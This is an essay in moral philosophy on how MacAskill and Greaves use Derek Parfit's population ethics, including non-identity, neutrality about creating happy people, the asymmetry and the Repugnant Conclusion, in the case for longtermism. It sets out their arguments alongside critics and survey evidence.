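# How William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves use Derek Parfit's population ethics in the case for longtermism

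## Parfit's ideas and the longtermism of MacAskill and Greaves

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders are concerned with the next thousands or millions of years. William MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to help others. He argued for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers. He and Hilary Greaves, also an Oxford philosopher and the founding director of the university's Global Priorities Institute, wrote the main academic defence, *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). Both works build on ideas from Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British moral philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford.

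Most of those ideas belong to population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Longtermists can hardly avoid the subject, because a policy with effects a thousand years from now will change who is alive then, and preventing human extinction determines whether anyone is alive at all.

### Part Four of *Reasons and Persons*

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) devoted the last of the book's four parts to future generations. He began with the non-identity problem, which concerns choices that seem wrong because of their effects on people who would not have existed if those choices had not been made. He then asked whether it is better if more people live, but found no theory he was willing to accept. The main obstacle was what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that some huge population with lives barely worth living would be better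 than ten billion people with excellent lives.

MacAskill treats the book's publication as the turning point for secular thought about these questions, which utilitarians and their critics had discussed only occasionally over the previous two centuries. He writes that Parfit opened up several areas of moral philosophy, and that population ethics is the one that "most shaped my worldview". Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, likewise describes a new subfield that rests largely on Parfit's insights. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, finds this history odd, because William Petty in the seventeenth century, Thomas Malthus, and the statisticians around Francis Galton all thought hard about the size and quality of populations. Some of that thinking was bound up with eugenics. Schliesser is right that interest in population is older than Parfit, but those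 writers mostly asked how to manage a population, while Parfit asked how to rank outcomes in which different people exist. Others had worked on that question before him (Jan Narveson published "Moral Problems of Population" in 1973), so 1984 should be credited only with the first systematic treatment of these problems.

A *welfare level* is a number representing how good a person's whole life is for them, where zero means neither good nor bad. An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It does not settle what anyone ought to do, which is the subject of *deontic* claims. Someone can agree that an outcome would be better and still deny that anybody has a duty to bring it about.

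The simplest axiology for populations is the *total view*. The value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare in it:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where wᵢ is the welfare level of person i and n is the number of people who ever live. Suppose one outcome contains three people at level 8 and another contains five people at level 6. The totals are 24 and 30, so on the total view the larger population is better, even though everyone in it has a worse life than anyone in the smaller one. Dividing by the number of people reverses the order, since the averages are 8 and 6. On the total view a new life also adds value by itself. A sixth person at level 1 would raise the sum from 30 to 31, and a sixth person at level −1 would lower it to 29.

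The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick distinguished the total view from the average view before Parfit did. Parfit looked for an alternative to the total view because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill is much more sympathetic to the total view in *What We Owe the Future*. Greaves and MacAskill adopt it as a working assumption for their calculations, then argue that their conclusion would hold without it.

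### The date of a harm

The total view gives wellbeing the same weight whenever people live, so someone at level 8 adds 8 to the sum whether they live now or in the year 20,000. Parfit gave arguments for this temporal neutrality that do not assume the total view, and longtermists have adopted them almost unchanged.

One of Parfit's examples, from his 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, is a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. None of the victims existed when the technician made the choice, but Parfit takes this to be morally irrelevant. In a smaller case, he argues that if I leave a man-trap on my land and it maims a five-year-old ten years later, I am to blame, although the child did not exist when I left it there. *Reasons and Persons* gives a similar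 example, in which broken glass left in the undergrowth of a wood wounds a child a hundred years later.

In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of the book, Plant (2023) points out that MacAskill opens his own case with nearly the same example. A hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail. If he leaves the pieces there, a child will later cut herself badly. MacAskill says it does not matter whether this happens in a week, a decade or a century.

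Such examples are meant to challenge what economists call a positive rate of pure time preference, a preference for good things to happen sooner merely because it is sooner. At a rate r, the welfare of someone living t years from now is multiplied by 1/(1 + r)ᵗ. Parfit observed that at 5 per cent a year, a single death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) make the point with a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people a hundred years from now. They think it clear that, if nothing else differs, one should save the two.

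Other reasons for discounting survive this argument. Greaves and colleagues note that a pound today is worth more than a pound in ten years, because people expect to be richer by then and an extra pound does less for someone who is richer. The same reasoning doesn't apply to pain, which hurts no less when the sufferer is rich. Uncertainty is also a good reason to give an event less weight. Parfit, discussing a single person's self-interest, says that a future event should count for less if it is less likely, but not merely because it would come later. MacAskill also accepts that people may have special duties to family and fellow citizens, and may owe something to contemporaries who have benefited them. He claims that future people matter significantly, not that their interests always deserve the same weight as those of people alive now.

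Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism arguably depends more on a zero rate of pure time preference than on the total view. They call the zero rate "near-essential" to their argument and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat it.

Parfit's examples concern only people who will exist whatever we do. He stipulates that the same people would be born over the two centuries whether or not the technician checks the tank. The child in the wood would also have existed either way, and without the glass would have walked through unharmed. Plant objects that MacAskill's slogan also covers hypothetical people, whose existence depends on present choices. Most people of the far future are hypothetical in this sense, and whether they count is much more disputed than whether a later date excuses a harm. This objection seems right. The broken glass example is a good argument against discounting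 for time, but it gives no reason to think that bringing more people into existence is good.

### Peace, a war that kills 99 per cent, and extinction

In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. The first war is worse than peace, and the second is worse still. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he says most people think the reverse.

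With ten billion people alive, a count of deaths supports the popular answer, because the war with survivors kills 9.9 billion and extinction kills only another 100 million. Parfit also counted the future history that the 100 million survivors could carry on and that extinction would prevent. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began a few thousand years ago. If the whole of this possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to about four tenths of a second.)

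MacAskill retells the comparison in *What We Owe the Future*, with figures that illustrate how it works on the total view. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical mammalian species does, and the population stays at its present size, about eighty trillion people are still to come. If the survivors would rebuild and their descendants would have lives worth living, extinction means losing those eighty trillion lives as well as the last 100 million people. That loss is about eight thousand times the death toll of the other war.

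Parfit's ranking depends heavily on whether the survivors would "rebuild". If they had only a one-in-ten chance of recovery, the war they survived would already have destroyed nine tenths of the expected future, and the gap between peace and that war would be the larger one. On these numbers, Parfit's ranking holds only if recovery is more likely than not, and his "very much greater" requires it to be nearly certain. MacAskill spends a chapter on whether civilisation would recover from a collapse and thinks it very probably would.

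Parfit had grounds for the comparison besides the total view, and he expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the vast loss of possible happiness. Others would care more that the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world had barely started. Schliesser makes a similar point in criticising MacAskill, arguing that someone can be attached to the survival of civilisation without defending that attachment with a population ethics of wellbeing. Parfit would have agreed, but an argument from the arts and sciences gives no reason to multiply the loss by the number of people who might live, and the longtermist's figures are so large because of that multiplication.

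### From three premises to strong longtermism

MacAskill's case has three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Bykvist, reviewing *What We Owe The Future*, calls these premises "innocent-looking". Parfit's broken glass example supports the first, within the limit already described. Parfit's remarks about the Earth's habitable future support the second, which MacAskill discusses in more detail. Eighty trillion future people would outnumber those alive today by ten thousand to one. If humanity lasts for hundreds of millions of years, with the same population per century, the ratio is at least a million to one.

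The claim that we can make future lives go better is mostly empirical. Many effects of present actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and colleagues illustrate the exceptions with a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is the clearest example of a state that persists in this way, so lowering the chance of extinction has lasting effects.

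Plant objects that the premises do not add up to a valid argument. Philosophers count too, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody concludes that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The objection is logically correct. A defender of longtermism will reply that the numbers differ enormously, since philosophers could not plausibly outnumber everyone now alive by ten thousand to one. But this reply assumes that the importance of helping a group grows with its size. That is easy to accept when the people will exist anyway, as in MacAskill's example that one should save ten people from a fire before saving one. It is harder to accept when the good consists in ten people existing instead of one, and accepting it there requires an axiology such as the total view.

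Even with that assumption, the conclusion is only that the long-run future is *a* key priority, which might stand beside global poverty or the treatment of animals. At the start of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill define *strong longtermism* as the claim that what matters most about our present actions is their effect on the far future, which begins perhaps a century from now. They then restrict the claim to the most important decisions people face, such as how a society spends its money or how someone chooses a career. A government that split its aid budget evenly between malaria and the prevention of future pandemics, because it thought the two equally important, could be longtermist but not strongly longtermist.

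### Parfit, Bostrom and Beckstead

MacAskill acknowledges his debt to Parfit in the 2022 book. In the academic paper, Greaves and MacAskill name two precedents for their argument, neither of them by Parfit.

The earlier precedent is Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that if total utilitarianism is true, people should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Many possible lives are lost with every delay, because the stars' energy goes unused in the meantime. But settlement could last for billions of years, so Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The other precedent is Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead started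 from somewhat broader assumptions and argued that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. Greaves and Tarsney cite the thesis's opening pages when they define strong longtermism in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

Parfit's influence on the paper is partly indirect. Bostrom quoted Parfit's comparison of peace and the two wars in a 2013 article, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". Greaves and MacAskill cite that article for the claim that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk has very high expected value (the average of the possible values, weighted by probability). Their opening also resembles Parfit's closing pages. They compare five thousand years of recorded history with as much as a billion habitable years to come, and say that if humanity's story were a novel, we would be on its first page. They do not cite Parfit there, or among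 the thirteen works they list in support of a zero rate of pure time preference, although *Reasons and Persons* has an appendix on the social discount rate.

Oxford University Press published the paper in 2025 as the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill cite *Reasons and Persons* twice. The first citation is unrelated to population and concerns the sense of "ought" that depends on what an agent has reason to believe. The other is to the chapter on non-identity, which they cite when raising a possible objection to their view, that the goodness of an outcome may have less bearing on what we ought to do when our choice also determines who will exist.

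## The non-identity problem and the value of adding happy people

The technician who neglects a tank of nuclear waste harms people who would have existed anyway. In the same 1983 essay, Parfit describes a choice that also affects who exists. A community must decide whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Under Depletion, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries and much lower afterwards, though lives will still be well worth living. Under Conservation, later generations will live much better. Parfit argues that Depletion is not worse for any of the people who come later, so he rejects the obvious explanation of why it seems wrong.

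### Why Depletion is worse for no one

The non-identity problem arises because a short argument leads to a conclusion that almost nobody wants to accept:

1. After two centuries, nobody alive under Depletion would have existed under Conservation.
2. The people who live then under Depletion have lives worth living.
3. Never existing would not have been better for them, so Depletion is not worse for them.
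4. Depletion is not worse for the people of the first two centuries either, since they gain from it.
5. An outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.
6. So Depletion is not worse than Conservation.

The first premise rests on the fact that who is born depends on when conception happens. If your mother had conceived a child a month later than she conceived you, that child would have grown from different cells and would have been someone else. Small disturbances can change the timing. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television broadcasts an hour early and so affected thousands of conceptions. A resource policy would also change whom people meet and marry, and the effects would grow with each generation. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if railways had never been invented.

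Premises 2 and 4 are part of the story, and premise 3 is hard to deny for anyone whose life is worth living. So the premise to reject is premise 5, the person-affecting view. Parfit rejects both it and "Wrongs Require Victims", his name for the corresponding claim about what people may do.

Parfit goes further and says that the absence of a victim makes no moral difference at all. To test this, he imagines two medical programmes, only one of which can go ahead. One would test pregnant women for a condition that handicaps the child, and treat those who have it. The other would test women before they conceive and advise those with a different condition to wait two months, when it will have disappeared. Either programme would result in 1,000 fewer handicapped children and 1,000 more healthy ones each year. If the state cancels the pregnancy tests, 1,000 people a year can complain that they would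 otherwise have been healthy. Nobody can make that complaint if it cancels the preconception tests, because the couples would have waited and had different children. Parfit thinks the programmes equally worthwhile, though he admits that some people he knows do not share this intuition.

His rejection of premise 5 is more secure than this stronger claim, because someone can think that Depletion makes things worse and also that it would be even worse if it had victims.

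### Parfit's wide person-affecting principles

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit replaced the person-affecting view with a principle he called Q. Under Q, if the same number of people would exist in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. Q implies that Conservation is better than Depletion, but it applies only when the number of people is the same, and it doesn't refer to what is good or bad for anyone. Parfit returned to the problem in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), which he submitted the day before he died, and called his earlier appeal to impersonal principles "a bad mistake".

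The paper compares two women. Clare can conceive now and have a child who will die at forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Sarah can only have a child who will die at forty. Most people think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare does not wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So the objection to Clare's act must concern the other child she could have had, rather than any harm to her actual child or violation of that child's rights.

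Parfit's explanation relies on what he calls existential benefits, an idea he takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. Being caused to exist with a life worth living is good for a person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On his Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whether or not the two outcomes benefit the same people. Clare's first child gains forty years and her second would have gained eighty. The principle is not a person-affecting view in the usual sense, since it allows an outcome to be worse even if it is worse for no one.

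Parfit also argues that the narrower alternative, which counts only what is better or worse for people who exist in both outcomes, leads to a circular ranking. Suppose that in outcome A Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80, in B Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60, and in C Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80. In each outcome, the third person never exists. On this view, A is worse than B because it is worse for Tom, B is worse than C because it is worse for Harry, and C is worse than A because it is worse for Dick. The Wide Principle ranks all three equally, since each gives one person 80 years and another 60. The compromise view, on which existential benefits count for something but less than ordinary ones, risks the same circularity.

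Parfit proposes a Wide Dual Principle for comparing outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. An outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total of benefits, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. If Tom and Dick each live to forty, the total is the same as if Tom lives to eighty and Dick never exists. The second outcome is better because it benefits each person who exists more. Parfit hoped that considering the benefit to each person would help him avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

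The paper matters for longtermism because existential benefits make extinction bad for reasons beyond the deaths it involves. Parfit imagines that everyone chooses a thousand-year life that leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends with them. Nobody is worse off, but he thinks this outcome would probably be very much worse than humanity's survival. He adds that it would be similarly wrong to increase or ignore risks to humanity's existence.

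David Boonin, in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), agrees that acts like Clare's make things go worse but denies that they are wrong, and compares them to not giving a small sum that would save a distant child. Parfit replies that in such comparisons, doing better requires a sacrifice. If the better act requires no sacrifice from anyone and has no other moral flaw, he says, it is wrong to make things go much worse. This seems right for Clare if waiting is no burden to her, but it is less clear for a whole society, which may have to give up a good deal for its successors.

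### Can we make future people's lives go better?

Plant uses the non-identity problem to challenge MacAskill's third premise, that we can make the lives of future people go better. If a policy causes Bob to exist instead of Angela, it does not improve Angela's life. Plant thinks it does not benefit Bob either, because existing is never better for a person than never existing. Plant concludes that we cannot help people in the far future.

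The premise has two readings, because "the lives of people in 2300" can mean the lives of particular people or the lives of whoever is alive then. In the second sense, a school can improve its leavers' results over ten years without changing any pupil's own results, because "its leavers" refers to different pupils each year. Parfit makes the same point about the phrase "her child" in Clare's case. On the second reading, the premise is true if Bob's life will be better than Angela's would have been. Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, a critical thread on MacAskill's book, argues that we can have obligations of this kind to those who come after us, whoever they turn out to be.

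Plant allows that a longtermist can call Bob's existence better for the world, but attributes this verdict to the total view, which many philosophers reject. The verdict requires much less than the total view. When the same number of people would exist either way, Q or the average view is enough. To deny that the future can be better without being better for anyone, Plant would have to accept that Depletion is no worse than Conservation. The objection therefore does little to weaken the third premise, though it shows that the premise is less simple than MacAskill makes it sound. Whether non-identity weakens our duties to future people is a separate, deontic question, which Mogensen discusses in *Staking Our Future*.

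Q does not settle whether Bob existing is better than nobody existing in his place. Plant's doubts about hypothetical people are more persuasive on that question.

### Neutrality about happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". John Broome later named the second half of this slogan the *intuition of neutrality*. According to this intuition, adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse in itself, leaving aside any benefits to others, such as delighting their parents or curing a disease.

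Kieran Setiya's *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book in the *Boston Review*, gives a figure that indicates how much depends on whether the absence of future lives is a loss in itself. If humanity survives for a million years at a tenth of its present population, 8 trillion people are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 8 million lives on average, more than saving a million people today. If the absence of those future lives is no loss in itself, only the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive count, and the same cut is worth about 8,000 lives. Extinction would still be a catastrophe, but preventing it would no longer outweigh nearly everything else.

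MacAskill accepts that neutrality would make the length of the future matter much less, and he tries to refute it in the eighth chapter of *What We Owe the Future*. A woman has a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will suffer from migraines. If she first takes supplements, she will have a different child without them. She could also have no child. Neutrality seems to imply:

- Having no child is exactly as good as having the child with migraines.
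- Having no child is exactly as good as having the child without migraines.
- So having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the child without them.

The last claim is false, since she ought to wait if nothing else is at stake. "Exactly as good as" is a transitive relation, so anyone who accepts both equalities must accept the conclusion. Broome had used the same kind of argument against Narveson.

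One response is to limit when neutrality applies. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, keeps the claim that the two worlds are equally good, but only if no other outcome would be better for the added people. This works when the same extra person could exist at either level 4 or level 5, because neutrality then no longer covers the life at level 4. It does not obviously help with the migraine case, because the two possible children are different people and no available outcome is better for the child who has migraines.

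### Denying that the outcomes are equal

A more promising reply is that neutrality does not require equal value. One option can be neither better nor worse than another because no common scale ranks them. Setiya makes this reply to MacAskill, arguing that having a child with a good enough life is "on a par with" having none. He compares this to choosing between being a philosopher and being a poet. Neither career is better than the other, but a philosopher's pay can still affect how good that career is. Philosophy can be on a par with poetry at either of two salaries, even though one salary is plainly better than the other.

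Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, shows that neutrality is consistent if the worlds with and without the added person are incomparable. Suppose two people exist at welfare levels 2 and 3, and a third could exist at level 4 or 5. The world with the third person at level 5 is better than the world with that person at level 4, but neither is better or worse than the world without that person. These claims don't contradict each other, because incomparability, unlike equality, is not transitive. So MacAskill's argument refutes only the version of neutrality on which the outcomes are equally good.

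The incomparable version has a cost that Broome calls greediness. Steele illustrates it with four outcomes, in which a dash means that the third person never exists:

| Welfare of | Outcome D | Outcome E | Outcome F | Outcome G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Third person | – | 1 | 3 | – |

Neutrality implies that D is not better than E. F is plausibly better than E, since it has a higher total (9 against 8) and is more equal. If D were better than F, it would also be better than E, so D cannot be better than F. But the second person is worse off in F (3) than in D (4), and the only thing that could offset this loss is a new life that was supposed to count for nothing. A new life can cancel a gain in the same way. G and F are incomparable, and F is better than E, so E is not better than G, even though the second person is better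 off in E. Broome concluded that neutrality would force us to call global warming neutral, because global warming will probably change the size of the population a great deal.

Steele thinks that Broome's conclusion depends on further assumptions about how to compare populations of the same size, and that total welfare is a less greedy standard for those comparisons. Even so, the result is awkward for Setiya. He objects to the longtermist view that the gap between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and extinction is much larger than the gap between peace and that war. Neutrality removes the larger gap, but according to Steele it also plausibly makes peace and extinction incomparable, even though under peace everyone now alive gains enormously and their descendants have excellent lives. *Puzzles for Everyone*, a reply to Setiya, criticizes him for rejecting the total view because of its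 repugnant implications without mentioning any of neutrality's costs, such as the implication that a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock.

Johann Frick's "Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry" (2020) offers a different defence, based on reasons for action. On Frick's account, our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on those people existing. Similarly, I have a reason to keep any promise I make, and so a reason not to make one I will break, but no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them. If the woman has a child, she has a reason to see that its life goes well, but this reason does not apply if she has no child. Wolfendale makes a similar reply to the migraine argument, that the woman has only a conditional obligation: if she has a child, she should have the one without migraines.

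This explains why she ought to wait without implying that she ought to have a child. It does not settle whether a world with a happy child is better than a world without one, the question MacAskill's argument addresses. A defender of this view must either call those worlds incomparable, and deal with the problem of greediness, or deny that morality needs such a ranking. The second option would be the deeper disagreement with Greaves and MacAskill, because they start from a ranking of outcomes.

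### Happy lives and miserable lives

Hardly anyone is neutral about creating people whose lives are full of suffering. The *asymmetry* is the view that adding a happy life is neutral but adding a miserable one makes the world worse. MacAskill doubts that these two claims can be held together, because he thinks any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good.

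Parfit's 2017 paper argues that if a wretched life can be bad for someone who would not have been better off unborn, then a happy life can be good for someone who would not have been worse off unborn. He concedes that it matters, both psychologically and morally, that a miserable person could complain that we created them, whereas a happy person we fail to create cannot. But a happy person we do create has a reason to be grateful. Parfit allows that avoiding complaints may matter more than earning gratitude, but insists that this is only a difference of degree.

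Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who argues for giving priority to reducing suffering, objects that MacAskill treats the asymmetry too briefly and that his claim about "any argument" is much too strong. He argues that suffering is a problem for whoever has it, but the absence of pleasure is a problem only if someone is deprived of it. Some theories of wellbeing in the tradition of Epicurus hold that the best state is freedom from disturbance, so a life can be bad but cannot rise above zero. Vinding also objects that the chapter never asks whether happy lives can make up for extremely bad ones. MacAskill replies that much of the chapter attacks neutrality, which is half of the asymmetry, and that a book for general readers can cover only so much. He also points to his next chapter, where he argues that the worst possible world is much worse than the best is good.

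Vinding is right about the single sentence, since his examples support one half of the asymmetry but not the creation of happy lives. They persuade only people who already see nothing wrong with the absence of happiness when nobody is deprived of it, a view Parfit and MacAskill do not share.

### What people say when asked

MacAskill also appeals to survey evidence. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In two of them, participants read about a world to which one happy or unhappy person was added, and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The original world held a million people in one experiment, and either nobody or ten billion people with neutral lives in the other. On average, participants thought that a happy person made the world better and an unhappy person made it worse, by roughly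 the same amount. Their judgements were stronger when the world had been empty, which is evidence against the idea that they were thinking of the new person's effects on others.

Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears that had a similar result. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought that a future child's happiness and suffering were both relevant to a couple's decision whether to have the child. Only 15 per cent thought that suffering alone was relevant.

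Other results in the same paper favour Vinding. Caviola and colleagues divided 474 Americans into two groups. They asked one group what share of a population would have to be extremely happy, with the rest extremely unhappy, for its existence to be better than its non-existence. They asked the other group the same question about the share of time within each person's life. Both groups answered about 75 per cent, or three parts happiness to one of suffering. Participants may have thought torture, the example of suffering they read, more intense than falling in love, the example of happiness. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment in which they specified that the happiness and suffering were equally intense, and people still wanted more happiness than suffering. In a pilot, they asked 172 people how many happy people a new world would need before they would press a button to create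 it along with ten people who suffer. The median answer was 1,000. Vinding notes that MacAskill reports the symmetrical finding but leaves out these results.

Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, has only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. The participants were also not very consistent. They thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, which few philosophers would accept. The experiments are still useful evidence against the claim that neutrality is plain common sense. They provide less evidence about Setiya's version, because the seven-point scale had no option for "incomparable", and participants who thought two worlds were on a par would probably have chosen the midpoint, just like those who thought them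 equal.

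## The Repugnant Conclusion and how far MacAskill accepts it

If every happy life adds value to the world, enough extra lives could make up for a large loss in the quality of everyone's life. This leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that however good the lives of ten billion people are, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

The total view directly implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of 1,000 billion, and 1,001 billion people at level 1 have slightly more. Parfit compares the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles that each contain a single drop. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion*, points out that prioritarianism, which ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of happiness, has the same implication. Rejecting theories that add up welfare is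 not enough to avoid the conclusion, because it also follows from premises that many opponents of those theories accept.

### From A to Z

MacAskill's argument in *What We Owe the Future* has three premises:

- *Addition:* an outcome improves if everyone in it becomes better off and some extra people with lives worth living exist as well.
- *Equality:* if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one with equal welfare and a higher total and average is better.
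- *Transitivity:* if Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

In A, ten billion people live at level 100. In A+, the same ten billion live at 101, and another 1,000 billion people live at level 1. Everyone in A is better off in A+, and the added people have lives worth living, so A+ is better than A by the addition premise.

The total in A+ is 2,010 billion and the average is about 1.99. Z has the same number of people, 1,010 billion, all at level 2. Its total is 2,020 billion and its average is 2, so by the equality premise Z is better than A+. By transitivity, Z is also better than A. If a life at level 2 seems too good to count as barely worth living, a larger number of newcomers at a lower level gives the same result.

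Parfit's own version, the Mere Addition Paradox, leaves the original people's wellbeing at 100 when extra people are added. Raising it to 101 strengthens the argument, because someone who thinks the extra lives count for nothing still has a reason to prefer A+.

### What other axiologies give up

Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, surveys the theories that philosophers have proposed instead of the total view, and finds a serious objection to each.

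The addition premise is false on the average view, since the average falls from 100 in A to 1.99 in A+. But the average view implies what Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with negative welfare is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare. Suppose ten people live at level 100. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 75, so on the average view it would be better to add the person at −10.

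Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a function g(n) of the population size, which rises with n but levels off towards a ceiling. If g(n) = 10n/(n + 10), for example, the ceiling is 10. Ten people at level 100 then have a value of 500, while any number of people at level 1 have a value below 10, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Variable-value views behave much like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones, where adding people hardly changes g. As a result, they also imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

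Theodore Sider showed that a theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without penalising extra happy lives. His formula counts the best-off person's welfare in full, divides the next person's by a constant r, the next by r², and so on. If r is 1.5, the combined value of any number of lives at welfare level 1 is no more than 3. But the formula favours the best off. If Jim's welfare is 100 and Bob's is 20, the value is about 113. If both are at 65, the value is only about 108, even though total welfare is higher and Jim and Bob are equally well off. Sider offered the formula only to show that such a theory was possible, and did not recommend it.

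*Critical-level views* subtract a fixed positive amount α from each life before summing:

V = (w₁ − α) + (w₂ − α) + … + (wₙ − α)

If α is 10, a life at level 2 counts as −8, so Z is far worse than A. But a large enough population at level 10.1 would still be better than A. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at level 10 is. Greaves describes the choice of α as a dilemma, because a low α leaves something very close to the original conclusion, while a high α means adding quite good lives makes the world worse, possibly by more than adding miserable ones.

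### Parfit's search for Theory X

Parfit used the name "Theory X" for the satisfactory theory he had failed to find in 1984. Since then philosophers and economists, including Arrhenius and Yew-Kwang Ng, have proved a series of impossibility theorems. Each theorem shows that no axiology can meet all of a set of conditions that each seem compelling. The argument from A to Z is a simple case, because nobody can consistently accept its three premises and deny the Repugnant Conclusion. Some theorems use no premise like the addition premise and instead include the condition that an axiology must not imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

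Greaves notes that every existing impossibility theorem includes the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion, or of a close relative, among its conditions. The total view satisfies all the other conditions, so accepting the conclusion and its relatives avoids the inconsistency in every theorem. That is a considerable argument for accepting the conclusion, but not a proof, because knowing that several claims are inconsistent doesn't tell us which of them is false.

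Parfit kept looking for another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) he considers an argument very like MacAskill's and rejects the equality premise. In his example, some people at level 100 rise to 200 while a million times as many others come to exist at level 1. Parfit agrees that this is an improvement. He denies that it would be better still if everyone were at level 2, because lives at that level would contain no art or science, no deep loves or friendships, and no other achievements. By the same reasoning, Z would be worse than A+. He adds that we might be obliged to choose the equal outcome even though it is worse.

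Parfit's underlying proposal is that each life worth living adds value that doesn't diminish as the population grows, but no number of much poorer lives can be better than many excellent ones. One objection is that we can move from excellent lives to poor ones by tiny steps, lowering the quality of life from 100 to 99 to 98, and at each step a big enough increase in numbers seems to outweigh the slight loss of quality. Parfit replies that neighbouring worlds in such a series are at most "imprecisely equally good". Like Setiya's parity, this relation is not transitive, so the series can end in a much worse world even though no single step is for the worse.

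Parfit himself raises the case in which his proposal is hardest to believe. One group lives at 101 and a million times as many people live at 95. If everyone were at 99 instead, then for each person who lost two points, a million worse-off people would gain four. Parfit has to deny that this would be better. He admits that the denial is not plausible in itself, and defends it only as easier to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. *Imprecise lexical superiority and the slightly less repugnant conclusion* (2019) argues that his view fails anyway, because it implies a conclusion nearly identical to the one he wanted to avoid.

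In his 2017 paper, Parfit says that his earlier rejection of a principle about total benefits "made two mistakes". He had rejected a strong argument merely because its conclusion was implausible, and he had discarded the principle when he should have made it one half of his Wide Dual Principle. He still does not accept the Repugnant Conclusion. A few paragraphs later, he compares a million people at welfare level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total welfare, but each person in it has a thousandth as much, and Parfit thinks it plausible that the smaller population is better. He concedes that this does not yet show how to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in general, since a larger total always counts for something and the numbers can keep growing. To avoid it in general, he still relies on the idea that no gain in numbers can make up for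 a great loss of quality.

### What 29 authors agreed in 2021

The remark about a mistake also appears at the end of *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* by Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 others, including Greaves, MacAskill, Broome and Ord. They agree on three points. A theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. Other properties of a theory also matter, and may prove decisive.

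The statement takes no position on the Repugnant Conclusion, on total utilitarianism, or on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. Its signatories agree for different reasons, and some reject arguments that others rely on. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion, because people cannot grasp very large numbers and may picture lives "barely worth living" as bad ones. Some doubt that "a life worth living" is well defined. Others point out that theories that disagree about Z may agree about every choice anyone will face.

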